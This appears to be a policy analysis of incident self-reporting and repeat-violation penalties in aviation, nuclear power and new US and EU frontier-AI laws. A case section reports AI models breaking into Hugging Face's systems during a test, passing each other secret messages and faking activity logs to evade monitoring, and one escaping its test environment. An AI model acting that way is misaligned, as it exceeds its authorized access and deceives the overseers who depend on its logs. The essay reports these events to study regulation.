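Aviation regulators in several countries give up some of their power to punish in exchange for reports of mistakes they might not otherwise discover. When a pilot drifts a few hundred feet from an assigned altitude and corrects the mistake, the crew may be the only people who know. A bank's trading loss, by contrast, appears in its accounts within a day, whatever the bank had forecast.

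### The waiver for American pilots

On December 1, 1974, a TWA jet approaching Washington descended too early and hit a ridge, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place about six weeks earlier and survived, but the warning did not reach other airlines. According to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by an official of the Danish aviation regulator, the crash led to the first American reporting system. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started the system in April 1975 and soon handed the job of receiving reports to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots.

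NASA receives the aviation safety reports and removes everything that could identify the people involved. It stamps the part of the form that has the sender's name, mails it back and keeps no copy. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone. These protections don't cover reports of crimes and accidents, which NASA forwards to other agencies with the names still on them.

Filing also protects a pilot if the FAA learns of the violation some other way, for example from a controller. In *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA promises not to fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's license if four conditions hold. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot is not competent to fly. The FAA must not have found, in any earlier enforcement action, that the pilot committed a violation in the five years before the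 event. And the pilot must prove that a written report went to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the day when the pilot learned of it or should have.

The waiver removes the penalty, but the FAA can still enter a finding of violation in the pilot's file, as DOM Magazine's *Changes To The Aviation Safety Reporting Program Increase Opportunities For Mechanics* points out. That finding rules out another waiver for the next five years. The reports themselves never count against anyone, so a pilot could file 20 of them and keep the protection as long as the FAA had not found a violation.

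Suppose the FAA notices one in 20 inadvertent altitude violations and would suspend the pilot for 30 days. A pilot who doesn't report a violation faces an expected suspension of 1.5 days. Filing a protected report reduces that to zero without making the FAA more likely to notice the violation. The report also adds nothing to the pilot's record, which removes the main reason for silence in the reporting models. The drawback for the FAA is that it never learns who most of the violators are.

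A pilot with a recent finding expects to lose 1.5 days whether or not a report goes to NASA. The five-year condition therefore leaves the pilots whose mistakes might be most worth knowing about with no legal reason to report, much as the EPA's Audit Policy does for repeat polluters. The condition probably affects few people. At these odds, a pilot who made one such mistake a year would have a 23 percent chance of a second finding within five years of the first.

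AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect 'Healthy Safety Culture'* reports that NASA expected its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to receive more than 100,000 reports in 2023, 52 percent more than in 2020, when the pandemic had grounded many flights. The program received an average of 11,000 reports a month in the first half of 2025, and the total since the 1970s has passed 2.3 million, according to its newsletter, *CALLBACK*. Wiles (2025), in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, reported for a pilots' association that a routine federal review in 2025 led some pilots to worry about cuts.

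### When a company reports itself

Airlines and repair shops have a separate arrangement, the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, and the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016) covers aircraft manufacturers. A company that discloses a violation normally receives a letter instead of a fine. The violation must be inadvertent, and the company must tell the FAA before the agency finds out another way, stop the violation immediately and carry out a plan to prevent a repeat. The FAA has to accept the plan and can check that the company follows it. The FAA can still refuse these terms and shut the company down if it doubts the company's qualifications, according to AviationPros' *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure*.

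Unlike the NASA system, this program lets the regulator learn who broke the rule and how they will fix it. It also depends on officials holding the company to its promise. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks on 46 planes, which had made almost 60,000 flights in the meantime. An FAA supervisor let the planes make another 1,451 flights before the airline inspected them and found cracks in six. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine a year later, after two of its own inspectors had complained. Critics worry that protected reporting shelters negligent companies, and here it did so for a year, although the program's written conditions should have prevented it.

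### Denmark's 2001 law

In 1997, Denmark's freedom of information law required its aviation authority to release the contents of reports from pilots and airlines. According to Christensen, by 1998 they were filing half as many reports as in 1996. In the Netherlands, prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers after a Delta jet had to abandon its takeoff in Amsterdam in 1998 because another plane was crossing the runway. The court found the controllers partly to blame but did not punish them. Moxon, a journalist at the aviation magazine Flight International, reported that the European air traffic agency Eurocontrol blamed the case for a 50 percent drop in incident reports.

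In 2000 the chairman of the Danish controllers' association explained on national television why members did not report their mistakes, and parliament changed the law the next year. Under the new rules, described in SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports must report safety incidents and can be fined if they don't. Those who report within 72 hours are immune from prosecution and discipline, unless the incident involved an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Revealing who filed a report is a crime. An employer can still retrain a controller or take one off duty, but only for safety reasons.

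Controllers have some incentive to obey the duty to report because pilots often see the same events. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller is immune only if the controller reported it too. Staying quiet is therefore risky even though nobody inspects the control room for unreported errors.

Danish controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the change and 980 in the first year after it, according to a 2004 guide to such systems by GAIN Working Group E, an aviation industry group. Pilots' incident reports also rose by more than 75 percent, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System* (2003), a paper Denmark submitted to ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency.

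The working group also describes a system for employees at Alaska Airlines. The table compares how the three systems treat someone who has made mistakes before.

| | American pilots | Danish aviation staff | Alaska Airlines staff, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report is | Voluntary | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Deadline | 10 days | 72 hours | Normally 24 hours |
| Effect of past mistakes | No waiver for five years after a finding | No fixed rule | Can lose protection after a "series of errors" |

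Alaska Airlines defined a series of errors as "anything over one," although managers had to judge whether the errors showed a lack of care. An employee's first honest report could therefore help remove protection from the second. The American rule for pilots avoids this by counting only what the FAA has found itself.

### Whether more reports mean fewer accidents

The 65-fold increase in reports does not show whether flying in Denmark became safer or more dangerous. Losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer than the rules allow, give a better idea of what changed. Controllers reported 15 of them in the year before the law and between 40 and 50 in the year after. If 60 occurred in each year, the detection probability rose from 25 percent to about 75 percent while the danger stayed the same. Most of the other new reports concerned smaller matters that controllers had not bothered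 or dared to report before.

Reports make flying safer only if someone uses them to fix a problem. Denmark's reports showed many cases of private planes entering runways without permission, mostly at one airport with a complicated layout, and the regulator began a campaign in autumn 2002. Christensen gives the number of such incidents each year:

| 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
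| 23 | 52 | 31 | 18 | 9 |

The campaign may have caused the 2003 rise by teaching pilots to recognize and report these incidents. The later fall of 83 percent could be a real improvement, or pilots could have lost interest in reporting. Total reports stayed at about 3,700 a year, which makes a general loss of interest less likely, but most of those reports came from other parts of aviation. There is no comparison group, and 2003 was the worst year, so regression to the mean may also have contributed to the fall.

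Organizations tend to interpret both increases and decreases in reporting as good news. NASA called the increase in 2023 a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture." At the Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs a reporting program for charter operators, monthly reports fell from 210 in January to 146 in June, according to its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025). The foundation suggested that flying had become safer but acknowledged that fewer people might be taking part. In its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*, it saw "encouraging signs" in the decline and promised to watch for "Reporting Fatigue."

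Both readings could be right, but the counts alone cannot confirm them. NASA warns users of its database that the several thousand altitude deviations pilots report each year may be over half of all those that occur, or a small fraction. The sample is probably also skewed toward violations that the FAA could have found anyway, because a pilot gains the most from filing when a controller seems to have noticed the mistake. Lofquist, who followed Norway's air navigation provider for three years, also found incident and accident reports to be a poor measure of safety while an organization is changing.

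The best evidence of a link between incidents and later accidents comes from outside the reporting programs. Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2016) studied US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that safety improved after accidents and obviously dangerous near misses, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning. This suggests that many reports will do little good unless analysts can spot the danger in an event that seemed harmless at the time. There seems to be no good estimate of how many accidents the immunity itself has prevented.

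Aviation regulators can forgive as much as they do partly because nobody can hide a crash. Accidents fall outside the American waiver and the Danish immunity, and independent investigators examine the wreckage and flight recorders whether or not anyone files a report. This limits the harm from dishonest reporting, because an airline that hid its near misses would still be found out if a similar incident ended in an accident. It also gives researchers an outcome to measure that airlines cannot easily hide. Fields where accidents can go unnoticed would lack both advantages.

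### Fines for nuclear operators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) punishes operators that report their own violations, but it reduces the fine for those that find and fix problems themselves. It sorts violations into four severity levels. Level IV violations, the mildest, usually bring no citation. Levels I to III lead to "escalated enforcement" and possibly a fine.

The base fine for a power reactor is the legal maximum for one violation, rounded down to the nearest $10,000. Level II violations carry 80 percent of that fine and Level III violations 50 percent. The maximum stayed at $372,240 in 2026, according to PRIA's *Nuclear Regulator Freezes Fines Despite Inflation in 2026* (2026), so the base fine is $370,000, with $296,000 for Level II and $185,000 for Level III.

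The policy published by the NRC (2020) then takes officials through up to three questions about the operator:

1. Has it had another escalated action within the past two years, or since the last two inspections if that is longer?
2. Did it find the problem itself?
3. Did it fix the problem promptly and thoroughly?

Suppose a power plant fails to make a report that the rules require, and the NRC classes this as a Level III violation that was not willful. The possible fines are:

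| Recent escalated action | Plant found the problem | Plant fixed it well | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Not considered | Yes | None |
| No | Not considered | No | $185,000 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Yes | Yes | No | $185,000 |
| Yes | No | Yes | $185,000 |
| Yes | No | No | $370,000 |

If the plant had another escalated action 14 months ago, and an NRC inspector noticed the missing report, the plant gets no credit for finding the problem. If it then corrects its procedures quickly, it pays $185,000, but it would have paid nothing if its own audit had caught the mistake first.

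A bad record therefore raises a plant's fine only if someone else has to find the violation, not if the plant finds and fixes it itself. This gives repeat violators the strongest reason to look for problems, whereas the FAA and the EPA withdraw leniency from such firms. Officials can depart from the table in unusual cases. For willful or more severe violations, they consider who found the problem even if the plant's record is clean.

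The look-back window is also unusual in that a company the NRC inspects every four years keeps an entry on its record for about four years, not two. A violator's record therefore doesn't lapse just because inspectors rarely come.

The legal maximum weakens the escalation for the worst violations. Doubling a Level I fine would bring it to $740,000, but the NRC cannot charge more than $372,240 per violation per day. It can charge for each day a violation continues if the operator knew about it and failed to act. The fines are still small for this industry. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling power at $40 per megawatt-hour takes in $185,000 in less than five hours.

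The NRC also generally takes no action over an inaccurate report if the operator corrects it before the agency has relied on it or questioned it. Operators therefore have a reason to correct errors quickly instead of hoping that nobody notices.

In September 2025, NRC Chairman David Wright approved a draft that kept these steps and clarified when an operator gets credit (*Proposed Revisions to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Enforcement Policy*). The new policy took effect on February 27, 2026 (NRC, 2026). Morgan Lewis, a law firm with nuclear clients, explains in *SECY-24-0009 Explained* (2025) that the policy uses the fine in force when the agency assesses the penalty, not when the violation occurred, and defines terms such as "repetitive" more clearly. The NRC took 73 escalated actions in 2024 and 71 in 2025, and companies that use radioactive material, not power plants, received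 the most, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026).

### The reactor oversight matrix

Few reactor violations lead to fines, because the NRC normally handles them through a separate system that changes how closely it watches a plant. Inspectors give each finding a color according to its risk, from green (very low) through white and yellow to red. Plants also report figures such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, which get colors too. The NRC combines the results in a matrix with five columns. Before the changes described below, it worked roughly like this:

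| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All results green | Standard inspections |
| 2 | One or two white results | Follow-up inspection of those problems |
| 3 | Three white results or one yellow in the same area of safety | Broader inspection, including the underlying causes |
| 4 | One red result, several yellow, or an area that stays degraded for more than a year | Extensive inspection of the whole plant |
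| 5 | NRC no longer confident that the plant can run safely | Plant may not operate |

The columns resemble the good and bad groups in Harrington's model, but there are more of them. Plants pay for the extra inspection hours and spend far more of their own staff time preparing for them. A white finding has traditionally counted for at least a year, and longer if the follow-up inspection shows that the plant has not dealt with the causes. A plant can therefore work its way back to the first column, while mines with pattern notices have found it very difficult to recover their standing.

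The steps also give plants a reason to argue over colors. Before the NRC finalizes a finding at white or above, it normally offers the plant a conference to make its case. Shutdown counts are harder to dispute or hide, because the power grid loses a large source of electricity at once. But critics in the industry worried that counting manual shutdowns might make operators hesitate to turn off a reactor when they should.

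Credit for finding problems does little to motivate an operator that prefers not to look, and a plant can have a good record because nobody has looked in the right place. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The oversight process had shown nothing alarming, even though the NRC keeps inspectors at every operating plant and the industry has far more independent oversight than most. The plant's owner had given the NRC inaccurate information about the lid's condition. It later paid a fine of $5.45 million, the largest in the agency's history, and $28 million to settle a criminal case.

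A May 2025 executive order required the NRC to revise the oversight process and reduce unnecessary burdens on plants. If the revision changes how inspectors assign colors to findings or how many hours they spend at a plant, white findings from before and after the revision will not be comparable. Bank examiners' findings have had the same problem since 2025. Unplanned shutdowns and equipment failures would be better measures, as long as the NRC keeps counting them the same way.

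## What current AI incident laws count and remember

Laws that require AI developers to report incidents are too new to have a track record like those in aviation and nuclear power. The first in the United States, California's SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow on January 1, 2027, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

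The three laws share most of their text. They cover "frontier" models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The strictest duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish and follow a framework, a document that explains how it measures and limits catastrophic risks. The laws list the topics a framework must cover but leave most of the content to the developer. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach, arguing that the technology changes faster than detailed rules could.

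### Which incidents a developer has to report

The text in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a critical safety incident as any of four events, and the other two states use essentially the same list:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
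- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. In that incident, a model has to help with weapons of mass destruction, commit an attack or serious crime without human oversight, or escape its developer's control. A model that broke into a company's network, caused $900 million of damage and hurt nobody would therefore seem to be exempt, unless it had also deceived its developer. Aviation regulators ask for reports of near misses, but only the clause on deception covers anything similar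 for AI.

California gives developers 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the law's text on CounselStack. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours after a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. New York's reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, and Illinois's go to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

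Each deadline depends on what the developer knows, so a developer that seldom checks what its models are doing will have less to report. Arlen described the same problem with companies that avoid auditing themselves. Outsiders can fill a small part of this gap. The portal on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* takes incident reports from both developers and the public, so a company attacked by a model could file one.

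The public will see very little of this record. All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymized totals, starting in January 2027 in California, January 2028 in New York and January 2029 in Illinois. Large developers must also send officials a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. Officials may learn from these summaries about problems that don't qualify as incidents, but the developers write them, and they are also confidential.

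### What a second violation costs

The table describes the penalties using the six features of a sanction with memory. The last column covers the EU AI Act's rules for the most advanced general-purpose models.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Failing to publish or report, false statements, breaking one's own framework | Same as California | Same, plus skipping the yearly audit | Any breach of the duties for these models, including reporting |
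| Weight | Severity | Severity | Severity | Nature, gravity and duration |
| Look-back window | None | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Threshold | None | Second violation | Second violation | None |
| Consequence | Up to $1 million each time | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
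| Who supplies the record | Developer reports incidents, attorney general must prove violations | Same as California | Same as California | Developer reports incidents, European Commission finds violations |

California's penalty section, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, sets the same maximum for a tenth violation as for a first. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies New York's two penalty steps. In Illinois and New York, a repeat violation raises only the maximum, so a court could fine a developer less for a minor second violation than for a serious first one.

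The New York penalty counts violations of the law's requirements, not incidents. Suppose one developer has ten critical safety incidents in a year and reports them all on time, while another has one and hides it. Neither law treats the incidents themselves as violations, so the second developer has one violation on its record and the first may have none. This approach avoids the main flaw of OSHA's inspection list, which singled out employers for reporting many injuries, and follows Livernois and McKenna's advice on penalizing false reports.

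But the requirement that developers follow their own frameworks weakens this protection. If an incident shows that a developer skipped a safeguard it had promised, the report could become evidence against the developer. New York's office has to consider passing reports to the attorney general, who brings the penalty cases, and Illinois sends reports directly to its attorney general. None of the three state laws gives those who report incidents the protection that the NASA system gives pilots.

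Suppose an incident reveals that a developer broke its own framework. If the developer reports the incident, the state learns of one violation, but if it does not and the state finds out anyway, the failure to report is a second violation. The table assumes that the state always seeks the maximum penalty and that New York treats the failure to report as a subsequent violation.

| | Fine if it reports | Fine if the state finds out | Reporting is cheaper if the chance of discovery is above |
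|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | $2 million | 50% |
| New York, no earlier violation | $1 million | $4 million | 25% |
| New York, one earlier violation | $3 million | $6 million | 50% |

New York's higher fine for a second violation gives a developer with a clean record more reason to report than California's flat fine does. This advantage disappears once the developer has a violation, because the higher fine then applies whether it reports the next one or hides it. The EPA's Audit Policy has a similar weakness with repeat polluters. But a developer that followed its framework faces no fine for reporting, so it would always report if it cared only about fines.

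Fines are unlikely to be the main consideration, though. A developer with $30 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million in less than an hour. New York's original law set maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million, but Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* explains that lawmakers cut them by 90 percent in amendments the governor signed in March 2026. Even $30 million is less than nine hours' revenue for such a company. A developer deciding whether to report is probably more worried about publicity, lawsuits and stricter laws.

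The New York and Illinois statutes also don't specify how long a first violation counts, or whether the attorney general must have proved it in court before a second one can cost $3 million. They don't mention settlements either, which many regulators use to end cases. Singapore and OSHA both specify how long past offenses count. In New York, the new office can write rules to implement the law, but the courts may have to decide what "subsequent" means. A violation in one state probably won't raise the maximum penalty in another, since each law sets penalties only for its own requirements.

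Every developer of a frontier model has to report critical incidents, but in all three states only those with more than $500 million in revenue can be fined for failing to do so. There is also no further step for large developers that keep breaking the law. The state can't suspend a model or stop a company from training a new one, even though regulators can close a mine or a restaurant. New York's original law would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that ban. New York and Illinois do require large developers to file a statement of ownership before operating there, a little like a license, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

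### Audits in Illinois

Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed its law on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. New York's original law had the same requirement, but the amendments removed it. From January 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the report. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

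An auditor could check a developer's incident reports against its internal logs, much as a researcher can compare injury logs with insurance claims. But the law requires an audit only of compliance with its section on frameworks and transparency, and the duty to report incidents is in a different section. An auditor may still examine that duty indirectly, because a framework has to explain how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, and the developer has to follow its framework. Whether auditors also search for incidents the developer never reported will depend on how they interpret their job.

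Employees are another possible source. Illinois and California protect certain employees who report dangers or violations, while New York removed its protections in the amendments. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the employee monthly updates on their response. The Illinois protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so other employees who notice one would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

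### The European rules

The EU's 2024 AI Act covers more models than the American laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of such models must track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay." These duties began on August 2, 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before then. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026.

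A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 sets deadlines that define "undue delay". Developers that sign it agree to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and other serious harm to health, property or the environment within 15. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the law.

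The EU AI Act's maximum fine for developers of general-purpose AI models is much larger than the maximum fines in the United States. For a developer with $30 billion in annual revenue, the 3% maximum is $900 million, 300 times New York's maximum for a repeat violation. When setting the fine, the Commission has to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the violation. The Act doesn't list earlier violations as a factor, whereas the EU's data protection law does. The Commission could still treat a repeat violation as more serious, but a developer can't work out in advance how large the fine for a second one would be.

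The Act's factors for fining other AI companies include earlier fines, but mainly those for the same infringement or conduct, which seems intended to prevent double punishment rather than to punish repetition. Another factor is whether the company reported the infringement itself, so a company that does may pay less. These companies include makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, which have a separate duty to report serious incidents. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of the rules for those systems, which were due to apply from August 2026.

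The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, a power that none of the three American laws provides. Such an order would prevent harm whatever the developer's incentives, but it does not depend on how many violations the developer has committed.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The California law faced its first real test in its seventh month, July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models and data, during an internal test of their hacking ability. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* recounts that Hugging Face had detected, stopped and announced the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

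California's law did not require OpenAI to report the hack to the state. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold," according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody had died or been hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. A spokesperson for the office said the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

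The clause on deception makes the case less clear than this suggests. Later in August, the AI research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the models had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. That looks like deception aimed at OpenAI's monitoring. KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only tests designed to provoke the deception, and this one was designed to measure hacking. If the exclusion did not apply, OpenAI's duty to report would have depended on whether the episode showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk." The developer, which has an interest in the answer, is the first to make that judgment.

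Most of what outsiders know about the incident comes from what OpenAI chose to publish or let others investigate. METR and Redwood could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. Their review was much weaker than an air crash investigation, in which the airline doesn't choose what investigators may look at.

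Within days, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. Mission Local reported that the California law didn't cover any of these incidents either. The state's first anonymized summary, due from January 2027, could therefore show no incidents for a year in which three developers admitted to break-ins. These incidents would be missing even if every developer had obeyed the law, unlike the injuries missing from employers' logs.

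It is hard to tell how often similar incidents had happened before. KQED noted in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to have disclosed a model's escape from a test environment. Others may have had such cases without disclosing them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

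State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That bill would also have required annual audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 after opposition from OpenAI and other technology companies.

The European code might also have covered it, because the code requires developers to report breaches, including cyberattacks by a model, within five days. But the Act's duties apply to models offered in the EU, and at least one of the models involved had not yet been released.

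### Enforcement so far

California does not seem to have penalized any developer under SB 53, and the laws in New York and Illinois could not have been used before 2027. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken the California law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the alleged violation was "especially embarrassing" because the law requires developers only to choose a safety plan and be honest about following it. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing state law but would not confirm an investigation.

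Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident. He can also use laws other than SB 53. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, reported that Bonta was also watching whether AI companies comply with state laws on consumer protection, data security and privacy. When OpenAI restructured as a for-profit company in 2025, it also signed a binding agreement with Bonta that requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model.

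That agreement may give the state more leverage than SB 53 does. Like a bank under a public order, OpenAI has specific promises to keep, and breaking them could hurt it more than a $1 million fine. But the agreement applies only to OpenAI, because OpenAI happened to need the attorney general's approval for something else.

### Attempts to change the rules

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The changes would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of such hacks 18 days earlier.

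The proposal addresses detection, because a developer can't report what it doesn't notice. It is also fairly narrow. It would presumably have covered the Hugging Face break-in, but probably not an incident OpenAI disclosed the day before, in which an unreleased model escaped its test environment and posted on GitHub. As reported, the proposal did not include higher fines or a step for repeat violations.

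Some observers suspected OpenAI's motives. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) that the added costs could protect established companies from smaller rivals, though he also thought the safeguards might be necessary. OpenAI itself had told Newsom in 2025 that large firms could absorb compliance costs but young companies often could not. Much of the concern about small companies would disappear if the new duties applied only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, as most of the existing ones do.

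The request came in the last days of California's legislative session, and it was unclear whether lawmakers could act in time. The gap was still a concern in November. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, said that California still needed to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The report describes SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence for later laws. By that standard, the law's narrow definition of an incident is a more serious weakness than its small fines, because it leaves out the evidence that lawmakers would need.

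On July 23, 2026, Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with Democrat Lori Trahan among its first cosponsors. The bill would set national standards for incident reports, independent audits and risk assessments, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It is partly meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules. After the Hugging Face incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add language on containing models and pushed for a committee vote in September, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026).

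Eleven AI bills cleared committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that doesn't become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, expected a national law no sooner than early 2027.

Each state can already let developers meet its reporting duty by following a federal rule that is at least about as strict, though Illinois will accept only a federal rule that also requires audits. A developer that chooses this route and then breaks the federal rule also violates the state law. In New York and Illinois, a missed federal report could therefore count as the first violation and raise the maximum fine for the next. If Congress instead overrides the state laws, as the White House has urged, violations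 recorded under them might no longer count.

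## What the cases suggest for AI incident rules

The new state laws leave AI developers to write most of the record that later penalties depend on. The table summarizes what happened in other fields, where either officials or violators wrote the record.

| Field | Who supplies the record | Chance of independent detection | Stake at the threshold | Effect on conduct | Evidence of hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
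| Driving and trucking | Police, cameras, roadside inspectors | Low for any one offense | License suspension, or closer scrutiny of a company | Fewer road deaths, at least at first | Some drivers pass points to others, some companies register again |
| Restaurants | Inspectors | High during a visit | Closure for days or weeks, or a poor grade | Better scores, disputed effect on illness | Inspectors round scores up |
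| Polluting plants | Inspectors and plants | 9% to 40% chance of inspection per quarter | Higher fines, more inspections | Faster repairs, probably lower emissions | Little at plants, though air is dirtier when public monitors are off |
| Mines | Inspectors, but operators for injuries | High for violations, lower for injuries | Closure of part of the mine | Fewer recorded violations after warnings | Appeals kept violations off the record |
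| Other workplaces | Employers | About 1% chance of inspection per year | Inspection, higher premiums, lost contracts | Inspections reduce injuries, effect of rising fines unknown | Strong |
| Bank supervision | Banks and examiners | High, but often late | Public order, growth limit, closure | Fewer risky assets after orders | Strong |
| Bank trading models | Banks | High for losses, low for poor forecasts | Up to a third more capital | Unclear | Fairly strong when capital is scarce |
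| Aviation | Pilots, controllers, airlines | Low for small errors, near certain for crashes | Little or none for a protected report | Probably safer where regulators act on reports | Strong before Denmark protected reporters |

Violators hid the most when they kept the record themselves, outsiders seldom checked it, and an entry had serious consequences, as with workplace injuries and bad loans. When officials kept the record, violators instead appealed entries or passed them to someone else. Danish air traffic controllers reported far more mistakes once an entry no longer had consequences for them.

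Polluting plants seem to be an exception, probably because deceiving regulators costs them much more than polluting does.

The last column also depends on what researchers could check. They found missing injuries and understated loans by comparing the official record with insurance claims and detailed loan data. Most leaks have no second record, so "little" evidence of hiding may only mean that hiding is hard to detect.

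Steeper penalties did not reliably improve conduct. At mines and other workplaces, the evidence for inspections is stronger than for heavier fines. The best evidence that memory itself matters comes from drivers in Quebec, who offended more once their old points expired.

An AI developer resembles an employer with an injury log. It writes the record, and officials have no routine way to check it.

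### What silence costs in New York

Under New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the maximum fine for failing to report a critical safety incident is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. A developer that does report still has to pay for any investigation the report sets off and for the damage to its reputation. If it cares only about expected cost, it will report when

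cost of reporting ≤ chance of discovery × (fine for silence + other costs of being found out)

Suppose reporting an incident costs the developer $10 million. If the fine is the only cost of being found out, staying silent is cheaper even when discovery is certain. A developer that also made a false statement about its safety framework could owe a second fine, but the total of $4 million would still be well below the cost of reporting.

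In practice, being found out would probably cost a firm much more than the fine. The table shows how likely discovery has to be before reporting becomes cheaper than not reporting. It also includes the fines in New York's original law, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* compares with the current ones.

| Other costs of being found out | Fine of $1 million | Fine of $3 million | Original fine of $10 million | Original fine of $30 million |
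|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | Never | 100% | 33% |
| $10 million | 91% | 77% | 50% | 25% |
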